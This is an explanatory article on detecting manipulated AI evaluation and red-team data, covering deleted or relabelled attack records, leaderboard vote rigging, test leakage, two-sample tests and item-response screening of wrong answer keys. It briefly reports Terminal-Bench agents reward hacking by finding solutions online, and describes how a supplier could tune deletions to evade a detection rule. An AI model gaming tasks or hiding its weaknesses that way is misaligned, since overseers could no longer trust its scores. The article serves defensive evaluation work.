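# Detecting manipulated evaluation and red-teaming data in AI testing

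## What it means for evaluation data to be manipulated

A person manipulates evaluation data when they forge, alter, remove or hand-pick part of it to change a test result they have a stake in. The result might be the share of questions a model answers correctly, a ranking based on website visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous replies, or the number of a safety team's hostile prompts that succeed against a model. People judge AI systems by these results, and those who collect, store and pass on the data often have a stake in them.

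An evaluation dataset contains the questions, answer keys, votes or test records used to compute an AI system's score. A red-team dataset lists attempted attacks on an AI system and shows which ones succeeded. An item is one question or task with its answer key. A record is one observed result: a model's graded answer to an item, one vote between two models, or one attack and its outcome. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer is right or an attack succeeded. The supplier provides the data and may also be the company whose model is being tested. The evaluator has to decide whether to trust the data.

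### From one record to a published score

Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a convenient place to follow a record because most of the path is public. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a visitor types a prompt, the site shows replies from two randomly chosen models without naming them, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A filter removes votes from conversations that mention a model's name. The remaining votes go into a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength number, chosen so that the gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. The probability that a model of strength a beats one of strength b is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven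 AI Model Evaluation*, a public model goes on the leaderboard once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

Here the visitor both writes the prompt and grades the replies. The platform controls the filter, chooses which models to pair and decides whether to list a model. A red-team record takes fewer steps to produce, and one company can do them all in-house. Someone writes an attack, the model replies, a grader marks the reply as a success or a failure for the attacker, and an analyst divides successes by attempts.

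### Four distortions and three aims

Take a red-team dataset of 1,000 attacks, 80 of which succeeded. The honest success rate is 8%. A supplier who deletes 40 of the successes leaves 40 among 960, or 4.2%, and every record still in the file is true. The other distortions can reach the same figure:

| Distortion | What the supplier does | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Invents 920 failed attacks that nobody ran | 80 successes in 1,920 (4.2%) |
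| Altering | Relabels 38 successes as failures | 42 successes in 1,000 (4.2%) |
| Removing | Deletes 40 successes | 40 successes in 960 (4.2%) |
| Selecting | Hands over 240 genuine attacks, picked so that only 10 are successes | 10 successes in 240 (4.2%) |

These manipulations differ in the effort they take and the traces they leave. Forging takes more work in this example because each invented failure only slightly dilutes the success rate, whereas deleting or relabelling a success directly reduces the number of successes. A second grader can catch a relabelled record because it still contains the model's reply, which contradicts the new label, but a deleted record leaves no reply to check. Removing and selecting records differ in degree, but selection usually happens before the evaluator knows how many records there were, as when an audited company picks the sample that its auditor will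 see.

*Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) distinguishes forged records, which it calls inserted, from altered records, which it calls replaced. An inserted record is one that the normal process never produced, such as a vote from a fake account. A replaced record is one whose true value somebody overwrote, as a colluding annotator might. The paper counts both kinds as corrupted but does not count deletions. For red-team data, where records are easy to delete, it is more useful to define a corrupted record as one that an adversary forged, altered or removed.

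Manipulators want to raise their own model's score, lower a rival's, or hide a weakness. On a leaderboard, the first two have a similar effect because rank is relative. In the simulations in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, an attacker needed 696 votes to lift the second-placed model to first, and 557 to push the first-placed model down to second. Hiding a weakness, by contrast, may barely change the overall score. Suppose 15 of the 80 successful attacks produced working malware. Deleting those 15 lowers the overall success rate only from 8% to 6.6%, but it lowers the success rate for malware to zero.

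### Poisoned training data and leaked test items

Training data poisoning happens earlier than the manipulation of evaluation data. An adversary plants examples in the data a model learns from, which changes the model, and a later test with intact data measures the changed model correctly. Manipulating test data leaves the model unchanged but makes the results wrong, so the remedy is to correct the evaluation records rather than retrain the model.

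Test-set leakage is easier to confuse with manipulation because both produce false scores. In leakage, the questions and answer keys are intact, but the model was trained on them. In *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, scored 16.1% on a subset of the ten-option benchmark MMLU-Pro, hardly better than guessing. After one pass of training on the test items, it scored 47.5% on the same items. An evaluator who compared that dataset with the original line by line would find nothing wrong. Cheng and colleagues add that leakage is mostly accidental, because text gathered from the web often includes benchmark questions.

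Khosravi and Huo count a result on a leaked item as a replaced record. That is reasonable for their purpose, since they want to know how many false results it takes to change a ranking, whatever made them false. Detection needs to treat leakage separately from an altered answer key, because leakage leaves evidence in the model's behaviour, while an altered key leaves it in the dataset.

### What a statistical test measures

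Suppose the evaluator's own past testing puts the model's honest attack success rate at 8%, and the supplier now hands over the relabelled file from the table, with 42 successes in 1,000. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that the test tries to rule out: here, that an honest process with an 8% rate produced this file. Under that hypothesis the evaluator expects 80 successes, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one in hand. For 42 successes or fewer it is about one in a million. (It is not the probability that the supplier is honest, which would also depend on how common dishonest suppliers are.)

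To set a rule in advance, an evaluator must pick a threshold. For example, a rule might flag any file of 1,000 attacks with 65 or fewer successes. Chance alone produces a count that low in about 4% of honest files, which is the rule's false positive rate. The rule's power is the probability that it flags a manipulated file. Power depends heavily on the corruption fraction, written ε, which is the share of records that an adversary may have corrupted. With 38 records relabelled, ε is 3.8% and the power is above 99%. With only 10 relabelled, ε is 1%, the reported success rate drops to about 7%, and the power is about 30%. A lower threshold would flag fewer honest files but miss more of the small manipulations.

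These figures are somewhat optimistic because they depend on the 8% being exact, when it comes from a finite sample, and on the attacks being independent. Red-teamers tend to try many variants of one trick, and the variants succeed or fail together. This makes the number of successful attacks vary more than it would if the attacks were independent, so the real false positive rate would probably exceed 4%.

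An evaluator who controls the dataset before release can avoid most of this guesswork. Cheng and colleagues plant extra items in a benchmark, each containing one of several trigger phrases, and assign each phrase an answer option at random. A model that never trained on the items can't know which option goes with which phrase. With B phrases and K options, the number of phrases for which the model's most frequent answer matches the planted one therefore follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a success probability of 1/K. This holds even for a model that always chooses the first option when unsure. With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of seven or more matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or 0.000073%. Cheng and colleagues trained five models on items planted in MMLU-Pro, and each matched at most one of the eight phrases before that training and at least seven afterwards.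 The false positive rate is exact because the evaluator did the randomising, whereas in the red-team example the evaluator had to assume what honest data looks like.

The power figures above also assumed an oblivious adversary, one who must choose the corruption before seeing the honest data. In this case, the supplier decided how many records to relabel before seeing how the attacks went. An adaptive adversary sees the honest data, or the published results, first. The 65-success rule flags an oblivious supplier who plans to relabel 14 successes almost half the time. An adaptive supplier who knows the rule and sees 80 honest successes can relabel the same number, leaving 66, and avoid being flagged every time.

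Khosravi and Huo treat every attacker on a public leaderboard as adaptive, since all of them can read the standings. They sort attackers by what else they know. Some must commit to corrupting a vote before its honest value exists. Others can see the honest vote before deciding whether to overwrite it, and the best informed know the whole sequence of honest votes, including future ones. Seeing the vote first helps because an attacker who overwrites votes blind wastes effort on those that already favoured the attacker's preferred model.

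Even a result that the assumed honest process would produce one time in a million or less establishes only that the data doesn't fit that process. It does not establish intent. If the evaluator expected 80 successes and found 42, the supplier may have relabelled records, but it is also possible that the developer patched the model between the two tests, a new grader applied a stricter standard, or the attackers were less effective that month. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as model version numbers, access logs or the original replies.

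### Observed cases and research demonstrations

Most published research on manipulated evaluations describes what an attacker could do. Real cases are fewer, and public accounts of them tend to lack detail.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark on which AI agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. Its *leaderboard integrity update* reports multiple instances of cheating and of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to complete a task without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. Most often, the agent has found the solution on the internet. The record of a pass is then misleading even if no person tampered with anything. The maintainers now require a step-by-step log for every passing trial, score hacked trials as zero and remove cheating submissions.

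Another reported case concerns RoboArena, a benchmark in which a distributed network of evaluators compares pairs of robot control programs on real robots (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025, *RoboArena*). In June 2026, Pertsch wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation", in part after tips from other roboticists. The maintainers say they have since changed their procedures. Outsiders would struggle to repeat a suspicious comparison because, as the essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out, robot evaluation is expensive and requires either large-scale simulation or actual robots.

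Selective reporting of scores is well documented, though people disagree about whether to call it manipulation. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of Chatbot Arena, found that a handful of providers could test several private variants of a model and withdraw scores they did not like. One provider tested 27 variants before releasing a model publicly, in second place. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating carries some random error, the highest rating will on average be about two standard errors above the truth. Arena disputes the size of the effect in practice, which it puts at around 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the bias shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This response is somewhat persuasive for models that stay on the site and keep collecting votes, but less so for launch-day scores. The platform can also distort rankings by removing models.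 According to The Decoder's report on the same study, the site deactivated 205 of 243 models without explanation, some of which may have served as reference points for the rest.

Vote rigging has mostly been shown to be possible rather than observed in practice. Simulations on past Arena votes show that a few hundred to a few thousand dishonest votes can reorder the top places, but in January 2025 the site's developers said they knew of no actual attempt. A forum user has since claimed to have rigged votes to win bets on the ranking. The operators disputed that such an attack would work, and the user's word alone is weak evidence. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) tested three other kinds of manipulation on LMArena data and found that all of them worked, but it left trials on live rankings to future work.

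Evaluation data can also be manipulated by removing votes. Deleting 2 of 57,477 ratings was enough to change the top model on one Chatbot Arena dataset, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The figure comes from *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), which searched for the most influential votes. Nobody is known to have deleted them for gain.

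All of these cases, observed or simulated, concern public leaderboards, where rivals and outsiders can compare findings and complain. Private red-team files get far less of this scrutiny, so a shortage of known manipulation cases would be weak evidence that they haven't been manipulated.

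## Comparing a supplied dataset with a trusted sample

The test of attack success rates in the previous section assumed that the honest rate of 8% was known exactly. In practice, evaluators may have only a trusted sample, say a few hundred prompts they collected themselves, and a much larger dataset from a supplier. They can then test whether both could have come from the same source, which statisticians call the two-sample problem. The null hypothesis is that both datasets came from one distribution, P. The alternative is that the supplied dataset came from a different distribution, Q.

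The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose features, the measurable properties on which to compare the records.
2. Choose a statistic that reduces the difference between the two samples to one number.
3. Shuffle the records between the samples many times to learn how large that number gets by chance.
4. Correct for the number of comparisons.
5. If the test still rejects the null hypothesis, find out which records drive the rejection.

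### A worked comparison of proportions

Suppose the feature is whether a prompt is hard, meaning that a fixed reference model fails on it. The evaluator runs the reference model on both datasets because difficulty labels in the supplied file could be false. In the trusted sample, 150 of 500 prompts (30%) are hard, compared with 480 of 2,000 (24%) in the supplied dataset.

If the supplied dataset and the trusted sample came from the same source, the best estimate of that source's share of hard prompts is the pooled share, 630 of 2,500, or 25.2%. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is √(0.252 × 0.748 × (1/500 + 1/2000)), or about 0.0217. Dividing the observed difference of 0.06 by the standard error gives z ≈ 2.8. Under the null hypothesis, z roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.006.

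A supplier would have to delete a lot of prompts to produce this gap. If the honest share of hard prompts is 30%, the file's 1,520 easy prompts should come with about 651 hard ones, so about 171 are missing, or 8% of the original file. Smaller deletions are much harder to detect. If the supplier had deleted only 43 hard prompts (2% of the original file), the test would flag the file about 10% of the time.

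Power also depends on the size of the trusted sample. In the table below, the supplied dataset stays at 2,000 prompts, the true shares stay at 30% and 24%, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a flag.

| Trusted prompts | p-value if the observed shares are exactly 30% and 24% | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 29% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 47% |
| 500 | 0.006 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 94% |
| 2,000 | 0.00002 | 99% |

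More supplied data can't make up for a small trusted sample. With 100 trusted prompts, even an unlimited number of supplied ones would raise the test's power only from 29% to about 30%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the trusted sample.

### Features and embeddings

A test on one label works only if the evaluator guesses which property the supplier changed. The evaluator can also compare other simple features, such as prompt length, language, topic, date and the output of the model under test. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit in which a company shares its model's predictions for the whole dataset but full records for only a subset. The auditor can then test whether the predictions on the subset look like a random draw from all of them.

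An evaluator can compare the content of prompts more broadly by using embeddings. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The evaluator must use the same embedding model for both datasets. Computing one vector per prompt is also safer than computing one per token (a word or piece of a word), because neighbouring tokens depend on each other. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) point out in *ASK-NN* that this dependence violates the usual assumption of independent observations.

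According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), two-sample tests can give different results on the same data in different representations. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that their embedding-based test responds only to differences that appear in the similarity scores. If the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, it has found no shift in meaning by that measure, but the two sets of texts may still differ in other ways.

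This limitation is serious for evaluation data because changing an answer key from B to C does not change the embedding of the question, and changing one digit in a maths problem probably changes its embedding very little. The evaluator therefore needs to test answers, grades and attack outcomes as separate features.

### Four statistics

For a single numerical feature, such as prompt length, let F(x) be the share of trusted prompts with at most x words and G(x) the same share in the supplied dataset. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

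D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

With 500 prompts in one sample and 2,000 in the other, D exceeds 0.068 in about 5% of comparisons where the data has not been manipulated. D is good at detecting a shift in the bulk of the data but poor at detecting rare, extreme changes. If a supplier pads 1% of prompts from 100 words to 1,100, D can rise by no more than 0.01.

The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far the records moved. It is the lowest average cost of turning one sample into the other:

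W = min over π of Σ πᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|

Here π is a transport plan, and πᵢⱼ is the share of the data that the plan moves from value xᵢ to value yⱼ. For one feature, W equals the area between F and G. The padded prompts would add 10 words to W (1% of 1,000). But W is also sensitive to honest outliers, and a single 100,000-word prompt in a file of 2,000 prompts would add about 50 words. With several features, W also depends on their units, so a feature measured in words will dominate one measured from 0 to 1 unless the evaluator rescales them.

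Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works for vectors and text as well as for single numbers. It needs a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two records are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over these draws. The formula adds the average similarity within P to the average similarity within Q, then subtracts twice the average similarity between P and Q. If P and Q are the same, the result is zero.

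In the hard-prompt example, let k be 1 if two prompts have the same label and 0 otherwise. Two trusted prompts match 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), two supplied prompts 63.52%, and one of each 60.4%, so MMD² is 0.58 + 0.6352 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.0072. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a kernel of this kind to compare which tools AI agents pick in a fixed set of situations. Such a kernel is characteristic when the list of options is finite, meaning that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A common choice for embeddings is another characteristic kernel, the Gaussian exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), with σ set to the median distance between records.

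An MMD test with a characteristic kernel can detect any difference between distributions given enough data, but it may need a great deal. If a supplier replaces a fraction ε of the records with forgeries from another source, MMD² is ε² times its value for a dataset made entirely of forgeries. At ε = 1%, it is one ten-thousandth of that value.

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a test that uses a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The evaluator labels each trusted record 0 and each supplied record 1, shuffles them, trains the classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same source, the classifier can only guess. With equal numbers from each side, its accuracy on n held-out records is then roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). With unequal numbers, high accuracy may not indicate a difference. For example,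 given 500 trusted and 2,000 supplied records, a classifier that labelled every record "supplied" would be right 80% of the time. To balance the samples, the evaluator can draw 500 of the supplied records at random. If half of the resulting 1,000 records are held out, the evaluator would need an accuracy of about 53.7% to reject the hypothesis of a common source at the 5% level.

A classifier can pick up combinations of features that nobody thought to test, such as a lack of long Spanish prompts about chemistry, but it has less power when the difference is simple. In the example, the best possible classifier given only the hard-or-easy label would average 53% accuracy, so the test would flag the file less than 40% of the time, while comparing proportions would flag it 78% of the time. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) attributes such losses to two causes: the test can't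 use the full sample to compute its statistic, and accuracy changes in discrete steps. However, Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman proved in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (2016) that, for two normal distributions that differ only in their means, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier is rate-optimal, meaning that the sample it needs grows at the same rate as for the best possible test. It could still need several times as much data, which matters when every trusted record takes human work.

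### Permutation calibration and multiple tests

The evaluator needs to know how large each statistic gets when the supplier is honest. A permutation test estimates this without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. The evaluator pools all 2,500 prompts, picks 500 at random to stand in for the trusted sample, and recomputes the statistic. After B shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one)/(1 + B). In the hard-prompt example, shuffles put an average of 126 hard prompts in the group of 500, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. About 0.7% of shuffles give a count at least as far from 126 as the observed 150, which is close to the p-value from the formula.

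The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that under the null hypothesis every assignment of the records to the two samples is equally likely. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) explains that the false positive rate then stays at or below the chosen level for any finite sample size. A random selection of shuffles is enough. Standard thresholds can be less reliable. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold of 0.068 is for features with few ties, but a hard-or-easy label has many, and shuffling puts its threshold at about 0.043. The observed gap of 0.06 exceeds only the shuffled threshold, so an evaluator who used the standard one would have passed the file.

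Records are not exchangeable when they come in related groups, such as a red-teamer's variants of one trick. The evaluator should then shuffle whole groups rather than single records. Similarity scores are also correlated, because each text appears in many pairs, so Rauba and colleagues shuffle the texts and recompute the scores each time.

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to calibrate the comparison when an authority has access to the supplier's full dataset. The authority draws many random samples of the same size as the supplied subset and measures each one's distance from the full dataset. It flags the subset if the subset's distance falls outside the range that covers 95% of the random samples' distances.

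Computing time matters for large datasets, since MMD on 2,500 prompts involves about 3.1 million pairs. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) describes a version that runs hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Zakharov and colleagues instead count how often a trusted record's nearest neighbour is also a trusted record, which takes little computation when the trusted sample is small. With 500 trusted and 2,000 supplied prompts, the expected count under the null hypothesis is 500 × 499/2,499, or about 100. A much higher count suggests that some kinds of trusted prompt are scarce in the supplied dataset.

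An evaluator who tests ten independent features at the 5% level has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one in an unmanipulated file. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Laberge and colleagues run two tests on each of two groups, so they compare each p-value with a quarter of the overall level. The hard-prompt result (p ≈ 0.006) would still be significant after correcting for four tests (threshold 0.0125), but not for ten (threshold 0.005). Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. An evaluator should choose the features before looking at the supplied data, because a correction accounts only for the comparisons included in the count.

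### Applications to language models

The most detailed application compares outputs rather than prompts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested whether companies that sell access to Meta's open Llama models serve the models Meta released. Their trusted sample was text they generated from the published weights, and the supplied data were the companies' replies to the same prompts. The kernel counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt had the same token.

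In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised models (which store their weights at lower precision to save money) and models with a hidden watermark in their output. It did much worse against the mildest form of quantisation. A kernel that counts only exact matches had less power because small samples may contain no two identical replies, although it can in principle detect any difference.

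Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one model, in the summer of 2024. They allowed for two legitimate settings of numerical precision and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from both at the 1% level. The test flagged 11 endpoints. Some deviations were large. Replies from one company's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from the reference as replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different developer's model. This is good evidence that the flagged endpoints behaved differently from the reference models, but cost-cutting, a bug or an undisclosed update could each have caused the difference.

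*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later applied the same method to quantised versions of smaller models and found lower power, below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05. With a false positive rate of 5%, this is hardly better than chance. Differences in the software that runs a model could also produce false results. The two studies used different models and settings, so neither power figure should be carried over to a new dataset. An evaluator can measure power directly by splitting the trusted data in two, deleting or altering known records in one half, and counting how often the test detects the change.

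### Honest differences and small samples

The main weakness of two-sample tests is that unmanipulated datasets also differ. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared sets of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models. They used MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 when two sets of texts are alike and close to 0 when they are not. Random splits of the collection scored 0.96 on average. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places only 0.05. MAUVE is not a formal test, but differences this large would probably lead most two-sample tests to reject the hypothesis that the samples come from the same distribution.

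A small p-value from a formal test doesn't show that two datasets differ by much. In *CondRelBench*, Anuyah, Dong and colleagues (2026) used an MMD permutation test to compare the medical papers, Reddit posts and synthetic paragraphs in their benchmark. All three pairs differed, with a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.002997. This is 3/1001, the smallest value that three comparisons with 1,000 shuffles each can produce, so it gives little indication of how different the texts are. In very large samples, even trivial differences become significant. For example, if 27% of prompts are hard in one dataset and 26.5% in the other, with 100,000 prompts in each, the p-value is about 0.01.

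After a rejection, the evaluator should look at the records that contributed most to it. With MMD, the evaluator can compute each record's average similarity to the trusted sample minus its average similarity to the supplied dataset. The records with the highest values show what the supplied dataset lacks. With a classifier, the evaluator can look at the records it labels most confidently. If these records suggest that the supplied dataset was filtered, for example to remove duplicates or non-English prompts, the evaluator can apply the same filter to the trusted sample and repeat the test.

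Differences in collection date are harder to account for. Suppose the trusted prompts all come from March, while the supplied dataset has 1,000 prompts from March and 1,000 from September. Of these, 300 of the March prompts and 180 of the September prompts are hard. The March share matches the trusted sample exactly, so the whole gap comes from September. The users may have changed, or the supplier may have deleted hard prompts only from September. The evaluator needs trusted prompts from September to distinguish these explanations. Trusted samples from several dates also show how much unmanipulated batches usually differ, which is a fairer standard than exact equality. Some tests make a similar allowance for a known fraction of corrupted data.

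A failure to reject is weak evidence of honesty. A supplier can build a sample to pass the test, and a small trusted sample can also let a manipulated file pass. If the trusted sample had contained 100 prompts, 30 of them hard, the p-value would have been 0.17 and the file would have passed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would have run from about −3 to +15 percentage points, which is consistent with anything from no deletion to the removal of about half of the hard prompts.

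## Finding altered questions and answer keys

The results of other models often reveal an altered answer key, which comparing prompts with a trusted sample would miss. Strong models should pass a sound item more often than weak ones. If the key is wrong, strong models tend to give the right answer and fail, while some weak models pick the keyed answer by mistake and pass. An evaluator can look for this pattern with only a table of which models passed which items.

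### Correlation with the total score

Suppose 80 models answer a four-option question whose correct answer is B. Based on their total scores, 40 models are strong and 40 are weak. On this question, 36 strong models and 16 weak ones choose B, while 1 strong model and 8 weak ones choose C. With the correct key, the correlation between being strong and being marked correct is 0.52. If somebody changes the key to C, the correlation drops to −0.28.

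The item–total correlation uses the full range of scores instead of two groups:

r = Cov(X, S) / (SD(X) × SD(S))

Here X is 1 if a model passes the item and 0 if it fails, and S is the model's total score. A common variant, the item–rest correlation, leaves the item out of S because otherwise the item is partly correlated with itself.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that the correlation between an item and the total score should be positive if the total captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability. This assumption is implicit in reporting a single average, as most leaderboards do. The assumption implies that the probability of passing an item follows the Rasch model, 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The chance of passing any item then rises with ability,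 so two items can't have a negative covariance across models, and each item must correlate positively with the total.

A negative correlation is a reason to inspect the item, but an intact item can also produce one. If a benchmark tests several skills and one item rewards a skill that high scorers tend to lack, the correlation may be negative even though the answer key is correct.

### Item response models

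Item response theory is a set of methods, first developed for human exams, that estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of items from the same answers. In the two-parameter model, the probability that a model of ability θ passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ−b))

The extra parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model of ability −1 passes 18% of the time and a model of ability 1 passes 82%. An altered key flattens or reverses this curve, so the estimate of a falls towards zero, or below zero if the software allows negative values.

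The two-parameter model has trouble with items that strong models consistently fail, because it has to explain the failures through difficulty or discrimination. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ−b))

The floor, c, is the pass rate of a very weak model, and the ceiling, d, is the pass rate of a very strong one. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, with the ceiling fixed at 1 and then at 0. A ceiling of 1 gives a curve that rises from c to 1 as ability increases, as it should for a sound item. A ceiling of 0 gives a curve that falls from c to 0. Their score for an item is the difference in fit:

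Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model. A positive score means that the falling curve explains the results better.

Estimating d freely and flagging the items with low values would be simpler, but it ranks items poorly. Of the 19,164 items that Land and Bikel fitted, 12,357 had an estimated ceiling above 0.999, so d barely distinguishes them. The fitting procedure can also converge on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, which would not have looked very suspicious, whereas Δℓ flagged the item.

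Bad items can also distort the ability estimates that all of this depends on. To limit this distortion, Land and Bikel first estimated ability from the 16,300 items whose results broadly agreed with the models' overall ranking, then held those estimates fixed while scoring every item. This probably works only if most answer keys are correct.

### Scalability coefficients

A scalability coefficient measures how well one item's results fit with those of every other item. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose one called the signed isotonic R². For each pair of items i and j, the method finds the non-decreasing function f that best predicts a model's result on j from its result on i. It then computes the share of the variation in j that f explains:

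R² = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − f(yᵢ))² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

The sums run over models, and ȳⱼ is the average result on item j. The method gives R² a minus sign if models that do better on item i tend to do worse on item j. An item's score is the average of these signed values over all other items, and the items with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

For pass-or-fail items that correlate positively, this is the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25. When the correlation is negative, the best non-decreasing fit is a flat line, which explains none of the variance, so the formula as written gives zero where Hardy and colleagues intend a negative value. An evaluator who implements the method should let f decrease when the relationship is negative.

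Hardy and colleagues tested how well different statistics rank known bad items. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen bad item looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Benchmark | Signed isotonic R² | Item–rest correlation | Two-parameter discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school maths | 0.908 | 0.789 | 0.711 |
| GSM8K (grade school maths) | 0.873 | 0.870 | 0.873 |
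| MMLU, five subjects | 0.861 | 0.871 | 0.837 |

The new coefficient is clearly better than the other two only on high school maths, and even there an older measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, reached 0.899. Its main advantages may be that it also handles partial credit and takes seconds to compute. All of these figures may be somewhat too high, because many of the "bad" labels came from Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed items that a correlation had already flagged. Bad items that correlations miss could therefore be labelled "good".

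### What the screening studies found

Truong and colleagues took results from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, for nine benchmarks with 40 to 91 models each. On each benchmark, they picked the 50 items that correlated worst with the others and gave them to reviewers, most of them specialists. For example, two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai exams. On the benchmark where the method did best, 84% of the 50 items had real flaws.

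The flaws were ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and faulty grading. In one maths problem, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, the correct option was the numeral seven, but the benchmark listed it as a three, probably because text-recognition software had misread the scanned page. An evaluator who saw only the wrong numeral could easily have mistaken it for tampering.

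Land and Bikel worked on a larger scale, with 114 models released between 2023 and 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether an AI judge can pick the better reply to a prompt, and three contain multiple-choice questions in maths or science. Before fitting the curves, they set aside 137 items with a tied or invalid most common answer and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. An evaluator looking for tampering should check those 1,685 by hand for items that every model failed. Altering the key of an easy question can make every model fail it, and correlations and curves can't detect the change when results don't vary between models.

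The method flagged 874 items by giving them a positive score. Of these, 81% (about 710) had a wrong label or no single best answer. Among the 200 highest-scoring items, excluding the subjective ones, 95% had a wrong label. Only 3% of the unflagged items had a wrong label or no single best answer, but there were about 18,300 unflagged items, so the method missed roughly 550 problem items.

These percentages also depend on a language model's judgement. Checking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read other strong models' arguments for and against each key and decide which side was right. They reviewed the top flagged items themselves and found that GPT-5.4 detected many failures but sometimes endorsed a key when "subjective" would have been more accurate. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of items, so the ranking depended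 little on the model that also served as judge. However, strong models could still share a misconception.

Some evidence suggests that strong models converge on wrong answers. The method flagged 6 of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions whose keys Land and Bikel treated as correct because independent experts had validated them. On these items, weak models answered almost at random and strong models agreed on a plausible alternative. A shared error like this looks the same in the results as a wrong key, so a person who knows the subject has to look at the question.

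Both studies found that results depend on the number of models used. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, since models from one developer tend to make the same mistakes. In Land and Bikel's data, 98% of the top 100 flagged questions were truly mislabelled when all 114 models were used, compared with 97% for 57 models, 90% for 29 and 71% for 7. An evaluator with few models may do just as well with a simpler rule. Counting how often the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200 with the full set of models.

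### How common honest errors are

None of these methods identifies the cause of a bad item, as Hardy and colleagues say of their own. To judge whether a set of wrong answer keys is suspicious, an evaluator needs to know how many errors to expect in a benchmark that no one has tampered with, and recent audits suggest there are many.

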